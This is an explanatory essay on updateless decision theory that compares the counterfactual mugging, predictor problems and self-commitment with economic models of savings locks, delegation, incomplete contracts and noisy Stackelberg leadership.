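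A commenter objected that the gain goes to a different possible self in both problems. In the commenter's view, the problems differ because the agent who sees Heads exists whatever its policy is, whereas in Agent Simulates Predictor a different choice can mean that the agent's situation never arises. Demski agreed and restated the distinction: an all-upside policy rules out some possible worlds for a certain improvement, while a mixed-upside policy rules them out as a gamble. Demski suggested that agents might need a separate mechanism for each, since all-upside cases seem to allow firm guarantees and mixed-upside cases seem to require compromise.

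In the economic case, commitment comes closer to having no downside. When a lock stops the saver from overspending in June, the same person has more money in retirement, in the same course of events, so nobody has to care about a June that didn't happen. The lock still has a downside for self-1, who objects in June because retirement savings then count for only β of their full value, but the saver eventually receives those savings.

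The mugging is more like the harm a lock does in an unlucky year than like the overspending the lock is meant to prevent. If the chance of a medical bill is 10 per cent, the lock in the first example saves $27 and costs $20 on average, so the saver should use it. If the bill then arrives, the saver has lost $200 to a policy that would have paid off only if no bill had come, much like the agent that sees Heads. But the saver would gladly have the lock open for a genuine bill, while the agent needs to pay on Heads to win the prize on Tails.

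### Whose judgement should count?

Amador and colleagues rank menus by self-0's preferences, as economists usually do in models of this kind. A natural defence is that self-1 knows more about June, but its choices are distorted because it gives too little weight to the future. This defence doesn't work for the mugging, because the agent that has seen Heads values money as it did before the toss and knows everything it knew then, plus the result. If two people had the same values, most of us would take advice from the one with more information.

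Economists also give the earlier viewpoint a smaller role than updateless decision theory does. They use self-0's preferences only to choose the menu, and don't need to claim that self-1 is irrational or should defer to the judgement made in January. An updateless agent still has every option open after Heads, so the case for paying does need such a claim.

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill rejects Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's functional decision theory, a close relative of the updateless theory. He proposes a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs: when an agent is certain what each of its actions will bring, it should take the one with the best result. Paying Omega after Heads violates this principle, since the agent knows it is choosing between losing $100 and losing nothing.

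In MacAskill's own example, an agent must take one of two open boxes. Taking the right-hand box costs $100. The left-hand box is free, but it contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death. A long-dead predictor put the bomb there because it forecast that the agent would take the right-hand box. If it had forecast the left-hand box, it would have left that box empty. The predictor made only one mistake in a trillion trillion forecasts. The agent is the last person in the universe, so its choice can't affect its reputation or any later dealings.

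Judged from the prior, a policy of taking the left-hand box even when there is a bomb in it carries a one in a trillion trillion chance of death. A policy of taking the right-hand box costs $100 almost every time. The first policy is better unless the agent values its life at more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars, so an updateless agent that sees the bomb takes the left-hand box and burns to death. MacAskill regards this as plainly wrong. The updateless agent's choice depends on the predictor having simulated an agent that sees a bomb. If the simulated agent saw an empty box, as a comment under the essay points out, then seeing a bomb shows that the predictor has made a mistake, and an updateless agent can take the right-hand box too.

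### The case for the earlier viewpoint

Replying to *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Demski argued that a decision problem should specify how agents come to face it, and that an agent should be judged by how well it does across all the cases this procedure can produce. In the bomb problem, the procedure includes the predictor's forecast and its tiny error rate. An agent that would take the left-hand box almost never finds a bomb in it. Judging the agent only by the rare case in which it does ignores almost all runs of the problem, in which it saves $100.

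The argument is strongest as a way of choosing a design. Someone who had to build an agent and send it through this procedure, knowing only the odds, would build one that takes the left-hand box. It is less clear why the agent facing the bomb should care about this. Other runs of the procedure don't help that agent, and MacAskill's version of the story has no other runs. Demski's test also requires a probability for each outcome before the agent has seen anything, and for many real decisions nobody has specified these probabilities.

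MacAskill also objected that judging by the prior seems to mean ignoring what one has learned. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, then tasted both and preferred hummus. Your prior favours avocado, but you should obviously choose hummus. Demski answered that the prior ranks policies, and the best policy is to eat whichever you turn out to like. If you began 60 per cent sure that you would prefer avocado, always choosing avocado would give you your favourite 60 per cent of the time, while tasting both and then choosing would always do so. This answer succeeds, but the earlier and later viewpoints agree about the sandwich, so the example gives no reason to prefer one of them when they conflict. Ordinary decisions are therefore of little use in settling the dispute.

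Demski also gives a reason that doesn't depend on averages. Separate decisions belong to one agent because they serve shared purposes, much as the parts of an animal work together to keep it alive, so good advice shouldn't set them against each other. If an agent wants its later self to pay and the later self refuses, the agent is working against itself. But Demski allows that an agent may care specifically about the world it turns out to be in. For such an agent, learning how the coin landed is partly learning what it values, so refusing to pay need not be incoherent.

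### Separating policies from acts

MacAskill thinks that much of the conflict is unnecessary, because rules, characters and single acts can be judged separately. Checkmate decides who wins a chess game, but a player who wants to win follows rules of thumb about openings and the value of the pieces. Similarly, it might be best to be the sort of person who cooperates with others, even if the best act on some occasion is to take advantage of them. MacAskill calls this view Global Causal Decision Theory. According to Demski, Daniel Herrmann, a decision theorist at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, also thinks the two sides are answering different questions, one about the best policy and the other about the best act.

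On MacAskill's view, it would be best to be an agent that pays in the mugging, but refusing would still be the better act once the coin shows Heads. However, policies also have to be judged from some state of belief, and an agent that judges them after seeing Heads will prefer to have been a refuser. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* (Schmied, 2026) makes this objection, arguing that once the agent knows how the coin landed, the other outcome drops out of the calculation, even if the agent is evaluating an entire disposition. Separating policies from acts therefore leaves the original dispute unresolved, because someone still has to say which beliefs to use when judging policies.

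Schmied proposes a different division of the subject, in which decision theory would still study which choices are rational and a new "commitment theory" would study what an agent should bind its future self to do. An agent would promise itself once, as early as possible, to always act as it would have wanted to commit itself to act. It would then pay Omega out of something like loyalty to its past self, without having to believe that paying is rational. This makes the behaviour easier to understand, but it doesn't give a later self without that loyalty any reason to pay.

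### Sophisticated and resolute choice

Philosophers had already argued about the same question for human plans. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), Edward McClennen discussed an article by the economist Robert Strotz that distinguished *myopic* from *sophisticated* choice. A myopic saver plans in January to save in June, but fails to do so. A sophisticated saver foresees this and buys a lock. McClennen defended a third possibility, *resolute* choice, in which the saver keeps to the January plan in June without a lock, because it was the plan.

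McClennen also observed that Strotz was mostly concerned with people who overvalue consumption in the near future, which is only a special case of *dynamic inconsistency*, the general problem of plans that one later wants to abandon. Dynamic inconsistency describes the mugging better than bias does. An updateful agent would like to commit before the toss but refuses to pay afterward, so its preferences are inconsistent over time, but it isn't impatient.

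The economists' self-0 is a sophisticated chooser. The incentive constraint in the savings model takes self-1's behaviour as given. If self-1 were resolute, self-0 could write down the ideal division for every shock and trust self-1 to follow it, without restricting the menu. In the mugging, a sophisticated updateful agent buys Nesov's contract if it can. If it can't, both it and Omega foresee that it will refuse to pay. A resolute agent pays. An updateless agent behaves like a resolute one, and it also keeps to plans it never made but would have made if it had thought about the problem in time.

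Whether resolute choice can be rational is still an open question. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* examines several defences of acting against one's current preferences. One is that it can be rational not to reconsider a plan. Another is that an agent should judge ways of deliberating by how well they serve the agent, then act on the best one even when that means doing something the agent doesn't currently prefer. This second defence starts from the same separation MacAskill makes but reaches the opposite conclusion about the act.

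Defenders of updating can reply that their rule isn't to blame for the lost $450, because the agent would have signed a contract if it had had the chance. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne defended standard decision theory in this way in 2004, for cases in which agents who can't bind themselves make a series of choices that ends in disaster. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, argues against this defence and shows that accepting it would have surprising implications for other debates in decision theory. The saver's case gives Meacham some support. If two savers have no access to a lock and one of them saves anyway, it would be odd to say that the other's way of choosing is just as good and that only the bank is to blame.

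The best argument for the earlier viewpoint concerns agents that can change how they will decide. A commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* pointed out that if an agent can rewrite itself today to pay in a mugging tomorrow, ordinary expected utility already favours doing so. An agent that updates would therefore choose to stop updating, at least for that mugging. It doesn't have to defer to its past beliefs, because it makes the change by its current beliefs and for its own benefit. But the argument only applies if the agent doesn't yet know how the coin lands. In Nesov's version, the agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed Heads, so by its current beliefs, changing itself to pay would lose it $100. To pay in that case, it must defer to an earlier viewpoint from which it never considered the question.

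## Does the trade-off remain when an agent can commit to a whole policy?

In the savings and delegation models, the earlier decision-maker needs to limit later choices because it can't make the rule depend on the state. Amador and colleagues use as a benchmark the case without this restriction, where a contract imposes self-0's preferred division for each shock, however strong the temptation. An updateless policy looks much like such a contract, because it can specify an act for anything the agent might observe.

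### Writing the state into the rule

The delegation example shows how much the restriction hurts the principal. With a bias *b* of 0.2, her average loss is 0.029 even under the best cap. If a court could observe the state *s*, she would order the delegate to choose exactly *s*, and her loss would be zero whatever his bias.

A court might also be able to tell only which of several equal intervals the state fell in. The principal then has a smaller delegation problem in each interval. If the intervals have width *w*, the best cap is *b* below the top of the interval, and her average loss is *b*² − (4/3)*b*³/*w*. Once *b* exceeds *w*/2, the delegate would always choose the cap, so she may as well fix the decision at the midpoint, for an average loss of *w*²/12.

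| Intervals the court can tell apart | Best rule within each interval (*b* = 0.2) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cap 0.2 below the top | 0.029 |
| 2 | Cap 0.2 below the top | 0.019 |
| 3 | Fixed decision at the midpoint | 0.009 |
| 5 | Fixed decision at the midpoint | 0.003 |
| 10 | Fixed decision at the midpoint | 0.001 |
| Every state | Choose *s* | 0 |

With three or more intervals, the delegate makes no decisions, but the outcome still follows the state more closely than it does under the best cap. Commitment reduces flexibility only when the rule can't be conditioned on the relevant information. Similarly, a saver no longer has to weigh the chance of a medical bill if the account allows withdrawals only for a hospital invoice.

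### A policy that needs no court

The saver's contract needs an outsider to check the invoice because self-1 has a reason to pretend that a bill has come. An updateless agent's later self has no such reason, because it just carries out the policy. The agent can therefore use private information as easily as public information, and the incentive constraint that shaped every menu in the savings model disappears.

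Such an agent would have no use for a lock either. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) prove a version of this for an agent that chooses its whole policy at once and can rewrite itself. They assume that the environment is fair, so payoffs depend on what the agent does and not on how its program produces the behaviour. A fair environment may punish agents for walking east, for example, but not for running on the wrong kind of processor. For any policy that includes self-rewriting, there is another that skips the rewriting and does what the rewritten agent would have done. Both policies earn the same payoff, and both were already available to the agent, so rewriting itself can never be strictly better.

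A similar argument applies to new information. A policy can ignore an observation, so an extra observation only adds to the available policies and can't make the best one worse ex ante. Suppose a bystander at the mugging offers $20 to anyone who can name the side the coin landed on. An updateful agent that looks at the coin wins the $20 but loses the $450 that the policy of paying was worth. If it had to settle its answer to Omega without looking, it would keep the $450 and guess right half the time, for an average of $460. An updateless agent that has committed to paying on Heads is still free to look and collect the $20, for an average of $470.

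### Yudkowsky and Soto on learning

Martín Soto argued in a 2024 online essay that agents face a basic trade-off between the benefits of learning and the strategic benefits of updatelessness. He described an updateless agent as scared to learn more than its prior contained. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that this gets the idea backwards. He argued that an updateless agent responds to news as its earlier self would have wanted, so it never needs to stay ignorant unless another party would punish it just for having learned something.

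Soto agreed, and explained that the frightened agent was a simplification for lay readers. Soto's trade-off is over whether a future act should depend on a piece of information. An act that depends on more information can suit the circumstances better, but it can also let others exploit the agent. The agent has to decide this in advance, and Soto sees no rule for deciding it that works whatever the agent believes. Agents with different priors will choose differently.

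One of Soto's examples shows that the trade-off is hardly a problem when the agent knows which situations it may face. Suppose that the parity of a distant digit of pi will matter only if a quiz host asks for it or Omega bases a mugging on it. The agent can resolve to calculate the digit for the quiz and to pay Omega whether the digit is odd or even, and so get the full benefit in both cases. But Soto argues that agents seldom know which situations they will meet or which facts will matter in them.

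Soto argues that an agent loses the advantage it wanted to protect if it learns everything first and decides afterwards which facts to use, because that decision depends on everything it learned. If the decision doesn't depend on those facts, the agent was following a fixed policy all along.

A variant of the mugging from Demski and colleagues shows how an agent's prior determines what its actions should depend on. The coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and Omega shows the agent 98 demonstration tosses before the real one. Suppose they all land Heads, which puts the chance of Heads on the next toss at 99/100. The real toss also lands Heads, and Omega asks for $100.

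If Omega predicted what the agent would do after seeing these particular tosses, a policy of paying after such a run costs $99 on average and brings in $10, so the agent should refuse. But Omega might instead award the $1,000 with a probability equal to the agent's chance of paying, averaged over every series of demonstration tosses it could have seen. Paying after this run then raises the chance of the award in all cases where the real toss is Tails, which are half of the total. It brings in $500 for every $99 it costs, so the agent should pay as if it had never watched the demonstration.

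An agent that doesn't know which Omega it faces has to average the two calculations. An agent that gives the first kind a probability of 50 per cent should pay, and one that gives it 90 per cent should refuse. So two updateless agents with the same evidence can act differently, as Soto said, and neither gives up anything as judged by its own prior.

This leaves less disagreement than the exchange suggests. Soto grants that updatelessness is exactly right for an agent that only wants the highest expected value from a given prior, but doubts that an agent should rely on its prior that much. This doubt is about the economists' assumption that the probabilities are known and correct. It gives no reason to think that an ideal updateless agent has trouble making its policy contingent.

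### A policy too long to write

An ideal agent goes through every possible observation before it acts, which no real agent could do. Twenty yes-or-no observations produce about a million histories. If the agent has two acts to choose from after each history, the number of policies has more than 300,000 digits. Demski and colleagues conclude that it isn't feasible to build a powerful agent that selects all its responses in one big computation, so a powerful agent will have to do some new thinking when it meets a situation.

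*UDT1.01* (Diffractor, 2024), a series of pseudonymous posts, distinguishes *plannable* observations from *unplanned* ones. The agent could decide ahead of time how to react to a plannable observation. An observation is unplanned if the agent couldn't write an entry for it in the policy or didn't write one.

The trade-off between commitment and flexibility returns when the agent observes something it did not plan for. Suppose the early agent can leave only one instruction for all such situations. It can tell its later self either to keep to whatever act looked best at the outset or to use its best judgement at the time. In most of these situations, keeping to the original act is $50 worse than using updated judgement. In the remaining share *q*, which resemble the mugging, using updated judgement is $450 worse ex ante. The rigid instruction is better if 450*q* is more than 50(1 − *q*), that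 is, if *q* is above 10 per cent. The saver used the same kind of calculation to decide whether to lock the account.

A better instruction would be to use updated judgement except where someone's treatment of the agent depends on a forecast of the choice it is making. That would separate the two kinds of situation, as the hospital invoice did for the saver. But the later agent has to recognise the exceptions, possibly in situations that the early agent could never have described.

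An incomplete policy loses less when neighbouring states call for similar decisions. They do in the delegation example, so a few intervals were enough to remove most of the loss. The economics paper *Unforeseen Contingencies* models a harder case, in which the ideal contract for sharing risk varies so finely with the features of the state that no written description captures it even approximately. Similarly, if the right act depends on whether a long series of coin tosses contains an even number of Heads, a policy that takes account of all but one of the tosses does no better than a policy that ignores them all.

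### Handing over to a stronger reasoner

Some gaps in a policy come from possibilities that the agent never thought of, and revising a policy after such *awareness growth* raises separate difficulties. Other gaps come from questions that the agent understands but hasn't answered, such as an uncalculated digit of pi. A single digit is easy to plan for because only its parity matters in the mugging, and the designer in Slepnev's example could cover both cases by writing a successor that pays. Planning is harder when the later agent will know far more mathematics than the early one can survey.

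Scott Garrabrant's *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017) explains why updatelessness about logic is harder than updatelessness about observations. In the usual toy models, an agent knows all of logic from the start and learns only empirical facts. Because it never becomes more capable, it can choose a policy once and its later selves can follow it without thinking. An agent with limited computing power becomes smarter over time. It can't store a policy covering everything it might later work out, so it has to choose a complicated program to run instead. The early agent then hands control to a stronger reasoner that it doesn't understand, rather than to a simple policy that it does.

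Garrabrant groups this problem with the question of how people could direct an AI more powerful than themselves. To avoid conflict between its past and future selves, an agent needs a single, lasting centre of control. That centre has to be simple enough for the early agent to follow, and the later agent has to keep using all its extra ability to serve it.

It isn't even clear what the entries in such a policy would be. For an agent that learns by calculating, Demski and colleagues replace the observation with the complete list of the agent's current beliefs. They work with *logical induction*, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and improving them over time. At any moment the method has assigned probabilities to only finitely many statements, and a statement listing all those probabilities would be much longer than any statement on the list. The early agent therefore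 has no probability for the thing its policy should depend on. Demski and colleagues describe an unpublished construction by Sam Eisenstat that deals with the size problem, but they still lack a satisfactory updateless theory for such agents. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* had already named the lack of updatelessness about computations as one of its two obstacles.

Holmström's principal knows less than the delegate she must rely on, but she lacks only the value of *s*. She knows which decisions are possible, how likely each state is and how large the delegate's bias is, so she can predict what he would do in every state and place the cap accordingly. An early agent that hands over to a stronger reasoner also knows less than its delegate, but it can't make that calculation, and often it can't list the options that a cap would have to exclude.

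In another respect, the early agent is better off than the principal, who has to take her delegate as he is. The early agent designs its successor, so it can try to give the successor the right way of choosing, which would make a restricted menu unnecessary. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* proposes a modest version of this, in which a logical inductor that has run for a short time selects a policy for using the conclusions of one that runs much longer. The early stage doesn't have to predict those conclusions, but someone still has to decide how short the first run should be.

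### Contracts that leave things out

A closer economic counterpart to the unfinished policy is the *incomplete contract*. *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts* (Maskin 2002) uses the term for a contract that depends on the state of the world less fully than the parties would like. Economists give three main explanations: a court may be unable to verify the state, the parties may be unable to foresee or describe it, or describing it may require too many resources. In the savings model, the court cannot observe the shock. An updateless agent with limited computing power needs no court, but it still faces the other two difficulties.

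*Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (Maskin and Tirole, 1999) shows that parties to a contract who can't describe future events in advance can still do as well as if they could, provided they can assign probabilities to their possible payoffs. The result holds under conditions that most models in the field satisfy. The parties write the contract in terms of payoffs and fill in the physical details once they know them.

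In Maskin's example, a seller will develop a good and a buyer will supply an input for making it, but neither can describe the good or the input yet. They agree that the buyer will later announce the good's value, the seller will announce its production cost, and the price will be the sum of the two plus a constant. If both tell the truth, that price gives each of them the full return on their own investment.

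The contract keeps them truthful by letting each challenge the other. Suppose the good is worth $80 to the buyer, who announces $60 to bring down the price. The seller can challenge this by offering a choice between buying at $70 and not buying. A buyer with a true value of $60 would decline, but this one accepts, which reveals the lie. The buyer pays a fine for any challenge, and the seller pays twice as much if the challenge fails, so the seller challenges only false announcements.

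An early agent could try the same approach by writing its policy in terms of value. It would tell its successor to find and take whichever act has the highest value by the original prior. The early agent then doesn't have to list the acts, but it still has to know what it can expect from the arrangement. Demski and colleagues face this problem when they extend their theorem to an agent that chooses one response at a time, knowing only that its later choices will follow the same procedure. The proof requires the agent to value a later choice at least as highly as if it already knew the best option. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. Maskin and Tirole's parties need the same kind of foresight, and Maskin concedes that it may be too much to expect of real people.

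The challenges don't carry over either. They work because buyer and seller both learn the true value and have opposing interests. When a successor reports what the original prior implies, the early agent is no longer there to dispute the report, and it wouldn't have understood the mathematics. A loyal successor has no motive to lie, but it may still have to apply the prior to questions for which the prior gives no sensible answer, and a fine can't provide one.

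*Cognition and Incomplete Contracts* (Tirole, 2008) drops the assumption that thinking is free. A buyer and a seller know of one standard design. They know it may be wrong, but not what would replace it. They can think harder before signing or pay to change the design later. If the standard design has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong and a change costs $10, finding the right design in advance saves them $2 on average, so spending more than $2 on thinking is wasteful. Tirole shows that they may still think too much, because each wants to avoid a bad position when they renegotiate.

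A single agent has no partner to outmanoeuvre, so this reason for planning too much doesn't apply to it. The advice to leave open what will be easy to fix later still applies, at least to ordinary decisions. Tirole cites work by Bolton and Faure-Grimaud on a single decision-maker, in which making a complete plan in advance allows a quicker reaction to later events but delays the first decision.

The advice fails in the mugging because renegotiation can't repair the policy there. A buyer and seller who discover that they have the wrong design can both gain from changing it, so they agree to the change. But once the coin has landed Heads, an agent that judges by what it now knows sees no gain in switching from refusing to paying, however valuable a policy of paying was ex ante. It would instead switch from paying to refusing, which the policy was meant to prevent.

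## What changes when commitment works by being predicted?

A padlock keeps a saver from overspending by taking an option away, so it works even if nobody else knows about it. Nesov's contract works similarly, by making refusal expensive. But an updateless agent keeps all its options, and after Heads it could keep the $100 without penalty. Its policy of paying earns money only through Omega's forecast, so the policy is worthless if Omega can't tell payers from refusers.

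### How good the forecast has to be

In the mugging, paying beats refusing only if Omega's forecast is right more than 55 per cent of the time. At accuracy *p*, paying is worth 500*p* − 50 dollars and refusing is worth 500(1 − *p*) dollars. If Omega is guessing (*p* = 0.5), paying is worth $200 and refusing $250. At *p* = 0.9, paying is worth $400 and refusing $50.

A single accuracy figure can mislead, however. Let *a* be the chance that Omega forecasts payment from an agent that pays, and *b* the chance that it forecasts payment from one that refuses. Paying is then worth 500*a* − 50 and refusing 500*b*, so paying is better only if *a* − *b* is more than 0.1, which is the $100 cost divided by the $1,000 prize. If 95 per cent of people pay, a forecaster who expects payment from everybody is right 95 per cent of the time, but *a* and *b* are both 1, so nobody has a reason to pay. A forecaster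 who never misjudges a payer but identifies only one refuser in five has an *a* − *b* of 0.2, which is enough to make paying better.

When the stakes are higher, even a poor forecast can make commitment worthwhile. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) analyses Derek Parfit's case of a hitchhiker stranded in the desert, who values avoiding death at $1,000,000. A driver offers a lift in return for $1,000 on reaching town, but leaves the hitchhiker behind if he thinks the promise is a lie. He judges correctly 70 per cent of the time. A hitchhiker who would pay loses $300,700 on average, while one who would refuse loses $700,000. At these stakes, paying is better whenever the driver's accuracy is above about 50.03 per cent. If he were right 99 per cent of the time, the payer's average loss would fall to $10,990 and the refuser's would rise to $990,000.

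### Commitment seen through noise

Economists have also studied commitments that work only if somebody notices them. In Heinrich von Stackelberg's 1934 model of two competing firms, the firm that sets its output first gains because the other has to adapt. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, credit Thomas Schelling with two conditions for such an advantage: the commitment must be irreversible, and the rival must reliably learn of it. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, asked what happens if the rival's information is slightly unreliable.

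In Bagwell's example, a leader and a follower each choose between S, the move the leader would like to commit to, and C, the ordinary competitive move. *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (Turocy, 2016) gives the payoffs, with the leader's first.

| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays S | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader plays C | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

The follower wants to match the leader. The leader gets one unit more from C than from S whatever the follower does, so if they choose at the same time, both play C and get 4. If the follower sees the leader's move first, the leader can play S and get 5, because the follower will match it.

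Now suppose the follower sees the wrong move 1 per cent of the time. In an equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. There is no equilibrium in which the leader always plays S. A follower who is certain of S treats any sighting of C as an error and plays S whatever she sees, so the leader can switch to C and collect 6. A follower who is certain of C plays C whatever she sees, and the leader's best reply is C. Without randomness, the only equilibrium is therefore the one in which both play C. The leader's advantage disappears however small the error rate is, because the follower is too sure of the leader's move to learn anything from the signal.

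Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) recovered the leader's advantage in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* by letting the players randomise. Suppose the leader plays S 99 per cent of the time. In 10,000 games, the follower sees C by mistake in 99 of the 9,900 games in which the leader played S, and correctly in 99 of the other 100. When she sees C, the leader is therefore equally likely to have played S or C, and both replies are equally good. She always plays S after seeing S, and plays S about 49 per cent of the time after seeing C.

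These replies make the leader willing to randomise because S and C both give him an average of 4.99. The follower answers with S about 99.5 per cent of the time when he plays S and about 49.5 per cent of the time when he plays C. The leader's average falls to 4.88 if the signal is right 90 per cent of the time and to 4.5 if it is right 75 per cent of the time. In Turocy's calculations, this equilibrium disappears when the signal's accuracy is just below 75 per cent.

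The equilibrium in which both always play C still exists, as does another in which the leader plays S only 1 per cent of the time. Van Damme and Hurkens's theory of equilibrium selection picks the one in which the leader usually plays S, and Huck and Müller's experiment supports their theory. Students played five rounds of a similar game, with a new opponent each time. By the last round, 19 of 20 leaders chose S when the signal was wrong 1 per cent of the time, and 14 of 20 did when it was wrong 10 per cent of the time. When the signal was perfect, 14 of 20 also chose S, which Huck and Müller attribute partly to boredom.

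Other economists found that the advantage of commitment depends heavily on how the follower observes the leader's move. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) proves that, except in special cases, at least one outcome of the game without noise approximately survives when the noise is small. But *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that a small cost of looking can destroy the advantage just as noise can. A follower who is already certain of the leader's move won't pay to see it, so the leader can deviate unseen. The advantage returns if the players are less than perfectly rational.

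### A predictor that reads the policy

Bagwell's argument depends on a follower who has her own expectations and can ignore the signal. Omega instead follows a fixed rule and pays on Tails whenever it forecasts that the agent would have paid on Heads. Forecasting errors therefore gradually make paying less valuable to the agent, but it remains the better policy until *a* − *b* falls to 0.1.

Parfit's driver could be more like Bagwell's follower. Suppose the trip costs him $500, so he should stop only if he thinks he has at least an even chance of getting his $1,000. He drives on if he is certain that the hitchhiker will refuse to pay, but if he is certain of payment, he dismisses any sign of lying, and the hitchhiker does better by refusing. So in any equilibrium without randomness, the hitchhiker stays in the desert. But in an equilibrium like van Damme and Hurkens's, the hitchhiker pays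 with 70 per cent probability, and the driver stops whenever the hitchhiker looks honest and 99.75 per cent of the time otherwise. The hitchhiker's average loss is then only about $1,750. Bagwell's result therefore applies to predictors that decide for themselves how much to trust their own reading.

A predictor may be able to read an agent's policy and see how likely the agent is to choose each act, whereas Bagwell's follower only gets a signal of the leader's act. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation (2024)* considers AI agents whose behaviour others can predict by giving up some payoff. It likens this to a follower who gives up some payoff to see the leader's *mixed commitment*, the probabilities with which the leader will choose each act. In Bagwell's example, a leader could show such a follower a policy of playing S 51 per cent of the time. The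 follower would still do best to reply with S, and the leader would average 5.49, compared with the 5 available when the follower sees the act itself.

If reading a policy takes effort, the problem in *The Fragility of Commitment* can return. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players (2023)* points out that the committing player doesn't know whether anyone is observing the commitment, because the observer decides how often to look. A predictor that expects to learn nothing may not look. Nesov's story avoids this by stipulating that Omega always makes a forecast.

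The kind of error also matters. If Bagwell's follower sometimes mistakes C for S but never S for C, seeing C proves that the leader played C, so she can't dismiss it. With a 1 per cent error rate, switching to C would earn the leader only 4.02 on average, so always playing S is an equilibrium again. *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games* (Greinecker, Meier and Podczeck, 2026) proves a related result for two firms that can choose any output within a range. If the follower's signal always falls within a narrow enough band around the leader's true output, the leader keeps almost the whole advantage. This holds in every equilibrium where the firms respond sensibly to unexpected signals. A predictor that reads an agent's program may make only limited errors like these. It could misjudge a borderline case, but it is unlikely to mistake a program that always refuses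 for one that always pays.

### Why clock time stops mattering

The saver has to lock up the money before the temptation arrives. A policy that works by being predicted has no such deadline, because the prediction can be made before the agent has thought about the problem, or even before the agent exists. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* includes a case called Planting Flowers, in which a creator examines an agent's code and runs it only if the agent will predictably plant flowers. The agent loses some utility by planting them, but less than it gains by existing.

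Suppose existing is worth 100 to the agent and planting reduces that payoff by 10. An agent that plants gets 90. An agent that reasons "I already exist, so I don't need to plant" would get 100 if the creator ran it, but the creator reads its code and never does. No agent could have made a promise before the creator decided, but its code still determined the decision, because the creator was responding to what the code would do.

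In *Functional Decision Theory (2017)*, Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation *subjunctive dependence*. Two working calculators show the same answer to the same sum even though neither affects the other. Similarly, an accurate forecast has to agree with the agent's decision because both follow from the same way of deciding. Ordinary causal influence is a special case of this relation, but correlation alone isn't enough. Suppose a forecaster uses only people's home towns, and is right nine times in ten about a town where nearly everyone refuses. If someone from that town adopts a policy of paying, the forecaster will still predict that they will refuse. In the earlier notation, *a* equals *b*, so paying achieves nothing.

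In a story, we can stipulate whether the forecast depends on the policy, but an actual agent would have to find out. There is no method for detecting such dependence from raw data, which Topper calls the biggest open problem in functional decision theory. There is also a conceptual difficulty, because if an agent's program in fact outputs "refuse", asking what would follow if it output "pay" means supposing something logically impossible. *Functional Decision Theory* accepts that agents must reason about such impossibilities.

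The policy therefore comes first in the relevant sense if the forecast depends on it, even if the forecast was made earlier. *The Commitment Races problem* makes the same point about several agents, where who moves "first" depends on who has learned about whose commitments. But an agent that recognizes this dependence will still refuse to pay in the mugging if it updates on Heads. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* accordingly splits functional decision theory into an unusual account of what depends on the agent's choice, and updatelessness.

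### Agent Simulates Predictor

Clock time is also misleading when the agent can compute the forecast itself. In Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent computes so much faster than the predictor that it can rerun the whole forecast before deciding whether to take only the closed box or both boxes.

An agent that updates on the forecast takes both boxes whatever the forecast is, because the extra $1,000 is there either way. The predictor foresees this and leaves the closed box empty, so the agent gets only $1,000. An agent that lacked the computing power to run the simulation, but understood that the forecast depended on its choice, would compare $1,000,000 with $1,000, take only the closed box, and end up with $999,000 more.

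Because the agent can learn the forecast, its policy has to specify what it will do after each of the two possible forecasts, which gives four policies.

| Policy | After the forecast "one box" | After the forecast "both" | Forecasts that would be correct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take one box | One | One | "One box" | $1,000,000 |
| Always take both | Both | Both | "Both" | $1,000 |
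| Do as forecast | One | Both | Either | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
| Do the opposite | Both | One | Neither | $1,001,000 or $0 |

An agent that does the opposite of the forecast makes a correct forecast impossible, so the result depends on what the predictor does when its reasoning fails. An agent that does whatever was forecast lets the predictor determine the result. The agent can be sure of the million only if it always takes one box. It can still run the simulation out of curiosity, as long as its choice doesn't depend on the answer.

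In Stackelberg's terms, an agent that responds to the forecast becomes the follower, even though the forecast was supposed to respond to the agent's policy. To remain the leader, the agent must decide to take only one box in a part of its reasoning that the slower predictor can reproduce, which raises the question of how early it should stop thinking.

The best policy also depends on how the predictor uses its forecast. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* considers a predictor that fills the closed box whenever it thinks the agent is at least, say, 95 per cent likely to take only that box. The agent should then take one box with a probability just above 95 per cent and both boxes otherwise. This earns nearly $50 more on average than always taking one box. If the predictor puts in an amount proportional to that probability, the agent should always take one box.

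### A promise that nobody made

Updatelessness can seem less strange if it is treated as a single, very general precommitment to do whatever the agent would have wanted to commit itself to. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* describes such an agent in a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The predictor puts $1 million in the second box if it forecasts that the agent, on seeing it there, will leave the $1,000 in the first. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, an agent that updates takes both boxes and averages $11,000. If that agent were offered a binding precommitment in advance to leave the $1,000 whenever the million is there, it would accept and average $990,010. The updateless agent never received such an offer, but when it sees the million, it realises that it would have accepted and so leaves the $1,000.

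One objection is that this agent never committed itself to anything. Someone who would have bought fire insurance if a salesman had called can't make a claim after the fire. Insurers pay only on signed contracts, and a bank can enforce only a lock that somebody has requested. A hypothetical commitment doesn't restrict anyone's options, so it has no effect in the economists' models.

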